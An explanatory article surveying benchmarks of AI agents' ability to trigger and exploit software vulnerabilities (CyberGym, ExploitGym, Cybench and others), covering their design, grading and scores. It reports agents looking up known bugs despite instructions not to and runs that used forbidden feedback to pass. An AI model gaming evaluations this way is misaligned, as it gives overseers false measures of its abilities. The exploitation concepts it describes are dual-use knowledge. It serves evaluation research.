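# Benchmarks of AI agents' ability to exploit native-code and web software

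## What an offensive cyber benchmark consists of

An offensive cyber benchmark tests how well an AI agent can attack software. An agent is a language model with software that lets it run commands, read the results and choose its next step. Testers place the agent in an isolated environment with a program or web application that contains a security flaw, give it a goal, and check automatically whether it reached that goal. The British government's AI Security Institute includes in its definition of such tests that the agent must complete the objective on its own.

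AI companies publish the scores in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. A model's offensive cyber skills can also determine whether the company releases it to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview says the company withheld the model from general release largely because of its ability to find and exploit flaws.

### From a flaw to an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone do what the software is meant to forbid. Many known vulnerabilities have an entry, called a CVE, in the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. An N-day (some papers write "one-day") is a publicly known vulnerability, usually one with a fix available. A zero-day is a vulnerability the software's maintainers do not yet know about.

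A triggering input only shows that a vulnerability exists, usually by crashing the program. Researchers also call it a proof of concept or a proof of vulnerability. An exploit uses the vulnerability to cause harm, such as reading protected data or running code of the attacker's choice on the target. Such code execution is the most severe outcome that most benchmarks score.

Turning a crash into an exploit can take much more work. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) describes the process as a ladder on which each step demands different skills, and criticises earlier tests for treating the crash as the last step. Some flaws never become attacks. *FrontierCyber*, which introduces a benchmark by the AI evaluation company Irregular, gives several reasons: the faulty code may not run in the system as deployed, an attacker's input may not reach it, or the flaw may not combine with others into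 anything useful. A benchmark that counts inputs that trigger flaws therefore measures a different ability from one that counts exploits, even on the same software.

### Native code and web applications

Native code is software that the processor runs directly. Much of it is written in C or C++, which leave memory management largely to the programmer. If a program reserves space for 100 characters and then copies 120 into it, the extra 20 overwrite whatever is next to that space. This is a memory-safety bug, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) cites reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla in which such bugs make up more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities.

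Reading the source code is often enough to understand a memory-safety bug but seldom enough to exploit it. As *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) explains, the attacker also has to work out how the running program arranges its data in memory and gain control over it in stages, which can lead to code execution. Triggering such a bug is easy to detect. Testers compile the program with a sanitizer, a tool that adds checks around memory operations and stops the program with an error report if a check fails. They then run the agent's input on the versions before and after the fix. A crash only on the older version is good but not conclusive evidence that the input reached the intended flaw. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) found that 39 of 1,052 inputs that passed this check had triggered something else.

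Flaws in web software more often come from errors in the application's rules than from memory errors. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Lunary, a platform for AI developers, where one user could delete another user's project, without causing a crash, because the code never checked for permission. To find such a flaw, an agent has to understand what the application is for, which pages and functions it has, and who should be allowed to use them.

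The possible harm is varied, which makes success harder to define. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025), in *CVE-Bench*, settled on eight outcomes that an automatic grader can observe:

- making the site unavailable;
- reading files on the server;
- creating a file there;
- reading a protected database table;
- changing the database;
- logging in as administrator;
- raising an ordinary user's privileges;
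- making the server send a request to a forbidden address.

A benchmark needs a separate check for each outcome and a separate set-up for each application. Zhu and colleagues spent 5 to 24 hours on each vulnerability. This helps explain why their benchmark has 40 of them, while CyberGym, which took its vulnerabilities from an automated bug-finding service, has 1,507.

Whether a vulnerability leads to harm also depends on mitigations, which are general defences that make exploitation harder without fixing the flaw. An operating system can load a program at random memory addresses so that an attacker cannot predict where anything is. A compiler can add a secret value, known as a stack canary, and a change to that value shows that the memory around it has been overwritten. A sandbox confines a program so that an attacker who takes control of it does not also control the whole machine. Testers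 have to decide which mitigations to leave on, and a score for native-code exploitation means little unless they report that choice.

### Six parts, with Cybench as the example

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is an older benchmark that makes a convenient example because its parts are simple. It has 40 tasks from four capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions, in which solvers prove success by retrieving a secret string, the flag.

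The **target** is the software under attack. Cybench's targets were puzzles that organisers built for professional-level contests between 2022 and 2024, in six categories that included cryptography, web security and the exploitation of native programs. The fastest human team took 2 minutes to solve the easiest task and 24 hours and 54 minutes to solve the hardest. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) argues that targets with a single flaw or one narrow path may make agents look more capable than they are, since real systems offer several openings and an attacker has to choose among them.

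The **information** is what testers give the agent about the target at the start. In one Cybench task, the agent received the address of a login server and a copy of its source code, with a dummy flag in place of the server's real one. Testers can make the same target easier or harder by changing only this information. CyberGym has four levels, ranging from the source code alone to the source code plus a description of the flaw, a crash report and the fix. CVE-Bench has a "one-day" setting with a description of the flaw and a "zero-day" setting without one. The name "zero-day" is somewhat misleading because the flaws are publicly known in both settings.

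A benchmark score depends on the agent's **tools and scaffold** as well as its model. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Cybench's agent worked in Kali Linux, an operating system that bundles security tools, and kept only the last three rounds of its work in memory. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the basic command interface with a fuller terminal, the best result from three attempts rose from 17.5% to 20% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell from 17.5% to 10% for GPT-4o.

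The **budget** limits how much an agent can do in one attempt. Cybench allowed 15 rounds of action; more recent tests allow hundreds, or set a limit in hours or money. Lee and Brumley defend a limit on turns, where a turn is one round of thinking plus one use of a tool. They argue that a cost limit penalises models with expensive providers, and that a time limit penalises models that happen to run slowly that day. These objections are sound, but a turn is not a perfectly equal unit either, since one model may reason far longer within a turn than another.

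The **oracle** is the automatic check that decides whether an attempt succeeded. For Cybench, it compares the submitted string with the flag. This can mislead, because an agent may get the flag without a genuine exploit. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) examined the runs of six models and estimated that the median model recovered 62% of its Cybench flags genuinely. Anthropic found the opposite error in its own Cybench grading, which had marked some correct submissions as wrong. To guard against false successes, ExploitGym adds a second AI agent, which reads the record of a successful run and judges whether the attack used the intended flaw. Lee and Brumley consider AI judges a source of bias and instead rely on checks that a program can carry out mechanically.

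Finally, the **scoring rule** turns the oracle's verdicts into a number, usually the share of tasks solved. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) observes that a nearly complete attack earns nothing under this rule. As an alternative, Zhang and colleagues divided each Cybench task into intermediate questions, such as which file contains the flaw, and gave partial credit. This changed which model scored higher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led OpenAI's o1-preview by 17.5% to 10% on whole tasks, but o1-preview led by 46.8% to 43.9% on the intermediate questions.

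### One attempt or several

An agent can behave differently each time it attempts a task, so the number of attempts affects the score. Pass@*k* is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in *k* attempts, so pass@1 is its single-attempt success rate.

Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks and an agent tries each of them three times. It solves two tasks on every attempt, solves three tasks on one attempt out of three, and never solves the other five. Nine of its 30 attempts succeed (2 × 3 + 3 × 1), so its pass@1 is 30%. It solves five of the ten tasks at least once, so its pass@3 is 50%. An agent that solved the same three tasks on every attempt, and no others, would also have a pass@1 of 30%, but its pass@3 would be only 30%.

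The gap can be large. If an agent solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its probability of solving the task at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For a task that it solves one time in five, the probability over ten attempts is about 89%.

On Cybench, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks with one attempt per task, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5%. With the best of three attempts, both solved 17.5%.

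Researchers do not use pass@k labels uniformly. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on web applications and simulated networks, reports both a "Pass@3 (Avg.)" and a "Pass@3 (Max)". Only the "Max" figure is pass@3 in the usual sense. The "Avg." figure is the average success rate over three attempts, and so estimates pass@1.

### Why the field left capture-the-flag exercises

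When Cybench appeared in 2024, the best model solved 17.5% of the tasks in a single attempt, and without hints no model solved any task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved 35 of the 40 tasks in all ten trials of each, a pass@1 of 100% on the tasks it was given. Anthropic did not run the other five because of infrastructure constraints, but this hardly affects its conclusion that Cybench is no longer informative enough about the strongest models.

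This is saturation, when scores are so close to the attainable maximum that a benchmark no longer distinguishes between models. It has happened with more than one company's models and more than one set of puzzles. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) cites a February 2026 evaluation by the AI Security Institute in which the most capable models solved nearly all medium to hard CTF challenges. Weaker models still score well below the maximum. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results between 17% and 27% on Cybench for four openly available models, even with ten attempts per task.

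Harder puzzles could have addressed saturation, but there were also doubts about what the puzzles measured. A CTF challenge is usually small and self-contained, and its author has made sure that a solution exists. Wang and colleagues argue in the CyberGym paper that such idealised settings miss the complexity of real software, and Zhu and colleagues add that retrieving a flag leaves out other serious attacks, such as altering a database. Zhang and colleagues had already argued that carefully chosen challenges can stand in for real hacking, and some of their tasks involve actual CVEs. Their argument is reasonable for individual skills, but not for navigating a large codebase that nobody designed as a puzzle.

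A benchmark can also be contaminated, meaning that a model has already been exposed to the tasks or their solutions. Competitors often publish their solutions after a contest, and these can end up in training data. Zhang and colleagues cite a result from another CTF benchmark, in which Claude 3 beat the median human score on a competition's 2022 finals but scored no points on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. They chose recent tasks for Cybench for this reason, but this prevents contamination only for models trained before the contests.

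Researchers therefore turned to real software. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* describes a progression from multiple-choice questions to CTF challenges, and then to more complex tests of particular capabilities, such as exploitation. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding et al., 2026) notes a similar move from static datasets to whole software projects in working environments. Using real software brings the task closer to what an attacker would face, but contamination remains a problem because known flaws also have a public history.

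The table lists seven benchmarks of this newer kind. Two of them include V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript in web pages.

| Benchmark | Target | Starting information | Success criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 1,507 known memory-safety bugs in 188 open-source projects | Source code and a description of the flaw, in the main setting | An input that crashes the version before the fix and not the version after it |
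| ExploitGym | 898 known vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel | Source code, a description and a triggering input | A flag obtained through code execution, and a judge's finding that the attack used the intended flaw |
| ExploitBench | 41 known bugs in V8 | Source code, a description and the fix | Up to 16 separately checked steps, from reaching the faulty code to code execution |
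| CVE-Bench | 40 critical CVEs in web applications | Access to the application, with or without a description of the flaw | Any one of eight harmful outcomes, in the original version |
| BountyBench | 40 flaws in 25 systems, each with a known bug-bounty payment | Source code and a running system; details of the flaw for the exploiting and fixing tasks | An exploit that works before the fix and fails after it, or a repair that stops a known exploit |
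| AgentCyberRange | 110 vulnerabilities in 15 web applications, and 8 simulated networks | Only an address at the hardest level; hints at the easier ones | A verified effect on a listed web flaw, or proof of access to machines in the network |
| FrontierCyber | Real phones, software, databases and networks with no planted flaw | A fixed starting position and goal, with no indication of where to look | A hidden value that only the intended security breach reveals |

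## CyberGym: reproducing known memory-safety bugs

CyberGym tests whether an agent can produce an input that triggers a memory-safety bug, given a short description of the bug. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, released it in June 2025, and the developers of the Claude, Kimi and GLM models have since reported scores on it.

### Where the tasks come from

Fuzzing is automated testing that feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes. Since 2016, Google has run OSS-Fuzz, a continuous fuzzing service for open-source software that has found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 projects. For each vulnerability, OSS-Fuzz keeps the input that caused the crash, reports the bug to the developers, and tests new versions of the program until the crash is gone.

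These records gave Wang and colleagues most of what a task needs. If an input crashes Monday's version of a program but not Tuesday's, one of the changes in between stopped the crash. The team searched those changes to find the fix. They then had the fix itself, the source code just before and just after it, and an input known to trigger the bug. For the description, they had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rephrase the note the developer attached to the fix. The median description is 24 words long.

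The team used GPT-4.1 to filter out developers' notes that explain very little or cover several fixes at once. In a manual check of 300 cases, the filter's precision was 96%. The team also removed duplicates and bugs they could not reproduce. The remaining 1,507 vulnerabilities were disclosed between January 2017 and April 2025 and come from 188 projects, including FFmpeg, OpenSSL and Wireshark. The median project has about 387,000 lines of code, and the median fix changes seven lines.

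### What the agent receives

CyberGym has four levels, each giving the agent more information than the one before. The last column shows GPT-4.1's success rate at each level in the 2025 tests by Wang and colleagues.

| Level | What the agent receives | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Source code from before the fix | 3.5% |
| 1 | Also a description of the bug | 9.4% |
| 2 | Also a record of which functions were running when a known input crashed the program | 13.1% |
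| 3 | Also the fix and the source code after it | 17.1% |

Level 1 is the standard setting, and most published scores are for it. The agent can also run a working copy of the vulnerable program on as many inputs as its budget allows and see whether each one causes a crash. It cannot test inputs on the fixed version.

In one run, GPT-4.1 searched the source code for the function named in the description, found a sample image of the right format in the project, and built a small malformed file of the same type. The first file had no effect, but a slightly changed version crashed the program. Many tasks need much longer inputs than this one. For comparison, Wang and colleagues cite a study in which human experts took about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from public reports.

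They chose Level 1 because public reports often describe a vulnerability without including a triggering input. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) calls it the most realistic level because Levels 2 and 3 give away part of the solution. Level 1 is the most realistic for a developer who has just received a bug report, but Level 3 is at least as realistic for an attacker, since open-source fixes are public and attackers study them to target users who have not updated.

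### The differential check

When the agent has finished, it commits to one final input. A program then grades this input as follows:

1. It runs the input on the version from before the fix, with a sanitizer switched on. If nothing crashes, the attempt fails.
2. It runs the same input on the version from after the fix. If this version crashes too, the attempt fails, because the fix did not remove whatever caused the crash.
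3. If only the older version crashes, the attempt counts as a success.

The second run lowers the score considerably. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* gave GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, one attempt of up to four hours at each task. The agent crashed the older version in 1,435 of the 1,507 tasks, or 95%. In 149 of those cases the fixed version crashed as well, which left 1,286 successes and a score of 85.3%. Those 149 cases made up two thirds of the agent's failures.

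The check can accept an input that triggers the wrong bug. In a task on HarfBuzz, a library for laying out text, the agent's input triggered a flaw in a different part of the font-reading code. The input passed because the developers had also fixed that flaw between the two versions. The 39 mistaken passes mentioned earlier all came from tasks whose materials appeared consistent. The audit found 89 mistaken passes across the whole benchmark, plus 10 passes with too little evidence to judge. Without those 99 passes, GLM-5.3's score falls to 78.8%.

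The check can also reject a correct input. The audit judged that in 217 tasks the supposedly fixed version still contains some or all of the original bug, so a correct input may crash both versions. Of the 149 rejected crashes, 20 had triggered the intended bug in the older version. In 110 tasks, including 39 of those 217, the description and the fix concern a different bug from the one OSS-Fuzz recorded. An agent that follows the description in these tasks may pass or fail depending on what else the developers changed.

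In all, the audit found inconsistent materials in 338 tasks (22.4%). Reviewers rechecked 90 of its labels blind and changed only two. The verdicts on individual inputs are less certain, because they came mostly from an automatic comparison of crash reports and from a language model, and nobody has validated them independently. The 78.8% is therefore a rough estimate. The agent might also have solved the other tasks if the instructions had been clearer.

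### What a crash proves

A genuine pass means the agent has found the faulty code in a large project, worked out what kind of file makes the program reach it, and built such a file.

An agent that causes a crash in CyberGym has not necessarily taken control of the program. The sanitizers label 882 of CyberGym's 1,507 reference crashes as forbidden reads of memory and 218 as forbidden writes. A forbidden read can expose data, but an attacker who wants to run code generally also needs a way to change memory. Without a sanitizer, the program might have kept running with no visible effect. CyberGym also feeds the agent's file directly to a program set up for fuzzing rather than to a finished product. It gives no credit for partial progress toward a crash or for steps beyond one. ExploitBench grades those further steps, and ExploitGym reuses part of CyberGym's collection to test for code execution.

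The skill carries over to unreported bugs. In the 2025 tests, agents produced 759 inputs that crashed a patched version. Wang and colleagues tried these inputs on the latest releases, where 35 still caused crashes, and traced those to nine zero-days that had been in the software for an average of 969 days. They then ran agents on the current versions of 431 projects without giving them any bug descriptions. GPT-4.1 found seven zero-days and GPT-5 found 22, with four in common.

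Wang and colleagues conclude that CyberGym is a reliable proxy for real-world ability because GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.1 both on the benchmark and in the open search, but a comparison of only two models is weak evidence for that. The zero-days better support the narrower claim that agents could already find new memory-safety bugs when their CyberGym scores were around 20%.

### Scores from 2025 to 2026

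The scores below come from Wang and colleagues, Anthropic, the GLM-5.3 audit, Tencent (2026), and TrendAI's *Ranked First on CyberGym*, which lists entries from the leaderboard as of August 2026. "Single model" means one model in an ordinary scaffold. A multi-part system divides the work among several agents or models and may add conventional security tools and stored knowledge.

| Date | Entry | Type | Score | Source |
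|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Single model | 17.9% | Wang and colleagues |
| 2025 | GPT-5, high reasoning effort | Single model | 22.0%, on 300 tasks | Wang and colleagues |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Single model | 67% | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Single model | 83% | Anthropic |
| July 2026 | Tencent's Xuanwu Atuin, using GLM-5.1 | Multi-part system | 84.0% | Tencent |
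| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Single model | 83.8% | TrendAI |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Single model | 84.5% | TrendAI |
| August 2026 | Microsoft's MDASH | Multi-part system | 91.0% | TrendAI |
| August 2026 | Sangfor AI | Multi-part system | 93.2% | TrendAI |
| August 2026 | TrendAI's AESIR | Multi-part system | 97.0% | TrendAI |
| November 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Single model | 85.3% | *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* |

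The models of 2025 did well mainly on bugs that a very short input could trigger. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 55% of the tasks whose known triggering input was shorter than 10 bytes, but only around 10% to 15% of those with inputs over 100 bytes, which make up two thirds of the benchmark. More reasoning greatly helped some models, such as GPT-5, which solved 7.7% of tasks at minimal effort and 22.0% at high effort.

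Less than a year later, Mythos Preview scored 83% with one attempt per task. The conditions differed from those in 2025, when agents had at most 100 rounds, but no plausible difference in set-up explains most of a rise that large. Smaller gaps may not reflect a more capable model, since Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.6 later rose from 67% to 74% with the model unchanged.

On CyberGym, a newer model can raise scores about as much as a better system. Tencent's comparison of systems is the cleanest because it holds the model fixed. GLM-5.1 scored 68.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, and 84.0% in Tencent's multi-agent system. A few months later, GLM-5.3 scored 85.3% in Claude Code alone. These results do not support the argument by TrendAI, a security company, that a better model adds a few percentage points and a better system adds 50.

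TrendAI's own 97% measures something different from Anthropic's 83%. AESIR uses seven models and a store of more than 15,000 inputs that worked on earlier bugs, covering over 180 projects. About 30% of its solutions came from fuzzing and similar methods that don't use a language model. TrendAI also developed the system over 60 rounds, and it learns from each outcome. This design suits a product that will be used on the same projects again, but the result is weak evidence of how an agent would do on a program it had never seen. The number of attempts behind any leaderboard entry also matters, because Wang and colleagues count a task as solved if any one of the listed trials succeeds.

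Agents can also cheat by looking up the bugs and their fixes, which are public. Tencent told its agents not to look up known vulnerabilities but did not block internet access, and it had to discard and repeat 127 runs in which agents had looked them up. Its first score, 85.1%, was also partly invalid because some runs had used feedback from the fixed version of the program. Tencent discovered this after discussions with the CyberGym team and corrected the procedure.

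The bugs may also have been in the models' training data. Wang and colleagues compared success rates on bugs disclosed before and after each model's training cutoff, and found no significant difference for four models from 2025. Nobody can repeat this test on CyberGym with today's models, because its newest bug dates from April 2025. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a successor from the same group, added more recent bugs and again found no significant difference. Claude Opus 4.5, run without a cost limit, succeeded on 34.2% of older bugs and 34.8% of newer ones.

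### Reading a score near the ceiling

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) calls CyberGym "essentially saturated". Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the bug, so it treats 95% as the maximum achievable score. It suspects that even 95% is too high, because the prompt does not make it very clear that only the described vulnerability counts, and an agent may stop after finding a different crash. Epoch AI adds that, according to Anthropic, frontier models cause a crash at least 95% of the time when any bug counts. GLM-5.3 also did so.

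TrendAI's 97% is above Epoch AI's maximum but doesn't contradict it, because a system that keeps trying may still trigger the intended bug even when a vague description makes it hard to identify. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* concludes that the difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than skill. depthfirst is a security firm with its own evaluations to promote, but the audit's findings support this conclusion.

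A high score still gives a lower bound on an agent's ability. An agent that scores 85% can usually produce a working triggering input from a few words about a bug, and GLM-5.3 took no more than four hours per task to do this. TrendAI puts its total model fees at about $6,000, or roughly $4 per solved task. Developers who publish a description of a flaw but withhold the triggering input therefore gain much less time than they used to. Large differences in score are also still informative, since a small model that scores 20% is clearly weaker at this work than one that scores 80%.

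Level 1 doesn't test whether the agent would have found the bug without being told about it. In CyberGym-E2E, agents get no description and must find a bug, trigger it and fix it. With $10 and 90 minutes per task, GPT-5.4 caused a crash in 67.9% of 920 tasks and produced a working fix in 65.9%, but the fix also stopped the original triggering input in only 22.2%. Most of the time, the agent had apparently found a different bug. Shi and colleagues count these as successes, which is sensible in a test of discovery. Removing the $10 limit raised Claude Opus 4.6's crash rate from 39.7% to 66.3%.

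Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) also withholds the description, and uses more recent bugs than CyberGym. Its score averages results on 60 tasks of this kind and 56 in which the agent repairs a flaw. In November 2026 a model listed as Wonder led with 80.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.3%, and its newer GPT-6 Astra only 41.1%. Vals AI counts a refusal as a failure, so Astra's low score may well reflect OpenAI's safeguards rather than a loss of ability.

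## ExploitGym: from a crash to code execution

ExploitGym gives the agent an input that already triggers a vulnerability, which is where a CyberGym task ends. The agent has to turn that input into an exploit that runs code on the target. Wang and colleagues, several of whom also built CyberGym, released the benchmark in May 2026. Their co-authors include researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but the academic co-authors designed the tasks and experiments.

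When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it could describe individual exploits the model had written but had no suitable score to report. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that no public exploit benchmark was difficult enough. Epoch AI adds that nearly saturated tests had hidden large gaps between models, which became visible again with ExploitGym and ExploitBench.

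### Where the 898 tasks come from

All the vulnerabilities are real ones that the software's developers had already fixed.

| Target | Tasks | Sources | Mitigations that testers can switch on or off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs from 161 projects, such as FFmpeg and OpenSSL | 520 | CyberGym and OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software | Random memory addresses; stack canaries |
| V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine | 185 | Google's ClusterFuzz service and reports by people | Random memory addresses; V8's heap sandbox, which walls off the memory that holds a web page's JavaScript objects |
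| The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system | 193 | Google's kernelCTF programme and its syzbot service | A random memory address for the kernel; a ban on user namespaces, a feature that gives ordinary programs access to more of the kernel |

ExploitGym draws its ordinary programs from CyberGym's collection. It leaves out programs that run scripts and already let a script use the system's files or commands, because an agent could run code there without exploiting anything. It also rebuilds every program without sanitizers, which would stop the program at the first memory error and prevent any exploit.

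Fuzzing finds only some kinds of bugs, so the team added flaws from OSV that people had found in other ways, such as by reading the code. These flaws came without inputs to trigger them, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one for each, and the team checked the results by hand.

For V8, Wang and colleagues used only reports filed after 2024, when the heap sandbox was on by default, so that tests with the sandbox on would use a defence the affected versions actually had. ClusterFuzz, a fuzzing service, keeps its crashing inputs private, but V8's developers usually add a test when they fix a bug, and that test can serve as a triggering input. Among the reports filed by people, the team kept those with a suitable file attached. This produced 403 candidates with both a triggering input and an identifiable fix. The team built the vulnerable version of V8 for each candidate and ran the input on it, and 185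 candidates remained after this validation.

ExploitGym's kernel tasks come from kernelCTF and Syzbot. In kernelCTF, researchers submit working exploits for the Linux kernel with a written explanation. With help from an AI agent, the ExploitGym team cut each exploit back until it only triggered the flaw, and removed the details of the attack from the explanation. Syzbot is a fuzzing service for the kernel whose reports include a short program that reproduces the bug. From these reports, the team chose severe memory-safety bugs and data races, which are errors that depend on the exact timing of two operations. They merged duplicate reports and confirmed that each remaining program still triggered its bug.

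### What the agent receives

For each task, the agent gets the vulnerable source code, the files needed to build it, the compiled program and a script that launches it. It also gets a description of the vulnerability, along with the input that triggers it.

The agent does not get the fix unless testers choose to include it. Wang and colleagues withhold it to make the conditions realistic, although many real attackers could read the fix, as with CyberGym's Level 1.

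The agent works in its own isolated environment, with four processor cores and 8 GB of memory, and attacks a separate copy of the program. It can contact that copy any number of times and reset it after a crash. A filter blocks the internet except for sites needed to install ordinary software packages and to build V8, so the agent cannot look up a published exploit. The environment includes no specialised tools for analysing or exploiting vulnerabilities, but the agent can install some and write others.

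### A flag and a judge

An attempt has to pass two checks.

The first is a flag, as in a CTF exercise. The system generates a new secret flag for each environment and stores it where the agent has no permission to read it. For ordinary programs and V8, the target runs under an account with very few rights, and only a separate helper program can read the flag, so the agent has to gain control of the target and make it start the helper. The team removed the functions for reading files and running commands from V8's test program because they would make this trivial. In the kernel tasks, the agent starts as a restricted user on a virtual machine and has to gain control of the kernel to read the flag.

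A correct flag proves that the agent ran code it should not have been able to run, but not that it used the vulnerability described in the task. Another AI agent, acting as a judge, then checks this by reading the full record of the run, the task materials and all the files the first agent produced. The judge rejects the attempt if the exploit relied on a different flaw or reproduced a publicly known exploit.

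Wang and colleagues tested two judges, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex CLI coding scaffold and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. Two of the researchers independently labelled 59 runs that had captured a flag, and set aside one that neither could decide. Of the other 58 runs, 30 had used the intended flaw and 28 had not. GPT-5.5 agreed with the human label on all 58. Claude agreed on 56, wrongly accepting two exploits for unrelated bugs. Even a perfect result on 58 runs is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%.

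Both judges then assessed the 313 flags from the runs that Anthropic had not carried out. They agreed on 294 (93.9%), and human reviewers settled the other 19.

Anthropic ran the trials of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview itself, and only Claude judged them. Claude's known errors as a judge favoured the agent. If it wrongly accepts two in every 28 unrelated exploits, as it did in the validation sample, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes should not have counted. Mythos Preview would still lead GPT-5.5, which had 120.

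### Results under the two-hour limit

In the main experiment, each agent had one attempt of up to two hours at each task, with the mitigations and the companies' safety filters turned off.

| Model | Flags | Successes | Ordinary programs (of 520) | V8 (of 185) | Linux kernel (of 193) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 |
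| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview succeeded on 17.5% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 on 13.4%. GPT-5.4 reached 6.0%, and no other model reached 2%. Mythos Preview had more than ten times as many successes as Opus 4.6, a far wider gap than on CyberGym.

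Cheng and colleagues describe the prompts as identical for all models, but Wang and colleagues note that Mythos Preview also received a file of additional instructions, which may account for some of its lead.

Low scores can also result from stopping early or refusing tasks, rather than from a lack of skill. Claude Opus 4.7 had fewer successes than the older Opus 4.6, but its runs averaged 14 minutes, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. In the records, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after deciding that a flaw was not exploitable. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds and GLM-5.1 refused 23, even with the external filters off.

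For the stronger models, V8 tasks were about as hard as those for ordinary programs. Mythos Preview succeeded on 20.5% of the V8 tasks and 20.6% of the others, and GPT-5.5 on 14.6% and 13.7%. The weaker models had too few successes for a useful comparison. Wang and colleagues consider V8 substantially harder, and agents did have fewer successes there, but the benchmark has nearly three times as many tasks for ordinary programs. Within V8, agents did better on flaws reported by people than on those found by ClusterFuzz. The team attributes this to people's tendency to report bugs with a clear security impact, while many fuzzer crashes are shallow.

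The kernel results separate the models more sharply. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 11.4% of the kernel tasks and Mythos Preview on 6.2%, while no other model had more than one success. There are good technical reasons for the difficulty:

- All running processes share the kernel's memory, so its layout is hard to predict.
- Many kernel bugs depend on timing that the attacker cannot fully control.
- An exploit for one version or configuration may not work on another.
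- A kernel crash leaves little information about what went wrong.

Wang and colleagues therefore treat kernel success as an especially important sign of advanced ability. The total score partly hides differences in kernel performance, since GPT-5.5 came second overall but had almost twice as many kernel successes as Mythos Preview.

The attacks were cheap compared with skilled human work. GPT-5.5 cost an estimated $35 per task on average, including failures, or about $31,000 for the whole benchmark and roughly $260 per success. Its successful runs took 50 minutes on average.

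### Flags captured through other flaws

Mythos Preview captured 69 flags without using the intended vulnerability, and GPT-5.5 captured 90 this way, or 43% of all its flags. Wang and colleagues read some of these runs and found that the agent usually noticed a more powerful flaw near the intended one while studying it, and switched. Less often, it decided that the intended flaw was not exploitable and searched the program for another by reading the source code or, in a few cases, by fuzzing.

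The team uses successes as its main measure so that every agent faces the same problem. Real software often has many flaws, some easier to exploit than the one in the task, and a model may already know of flaws in an old version. Requiring agents to exploit the given flaw also matches a common defensive need, finding out how serious a particular bug is. The team reports flags as well because it considers finding and exploiting another flaw an important ability in its own right.

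The success count is useful to a developer who needs to know whether an agent can exploit a specific bug, for example when deciding which of 50 bug reports to handle first. An attacker can use any flaw that works, so the flag count is closer to what an attacker could achieve against these programs. However, the flag count is a poor measure of the ability to find unknown flaws, because the programs are old versions with known bugs, and some of the 159 extra flags may depend on flaws that the models had learned about in training.

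### Longer runs

GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of tasks under the two-hour limit, and Mythos Preview on 24%. ExploitGym therefore tested Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 with a six-hour limit, but left out the other models because of the cost.

Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes within the first 30 minutes and then made almost no progress. Mythos Preview kept adding successes well after the two-hour mark and had not clearly levelled off by the end. The two-hour limit behind the published scores therefore lowers Mythos Preview's score but has almost no effect on Opus 4.6's.

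Different models also solved different tasks. With two hours per task, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had 91 successes in common, and all seven models together solved 190 tasks. The six-hour runs raised this total to 239, or 26.6% of the benchmark. An attacker with access to several models could therefore do considerably better than one using only the best model, if they can tell which attempts worked, as is usually possible with code execution.

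### With the mitigations on

The scores so far are for programs that lack defences most current systems have. Wang and colleagues switched on the standard mitigations and had each agent retry only the tasks it had already solved. Each cell shows the number of successes before and after.

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
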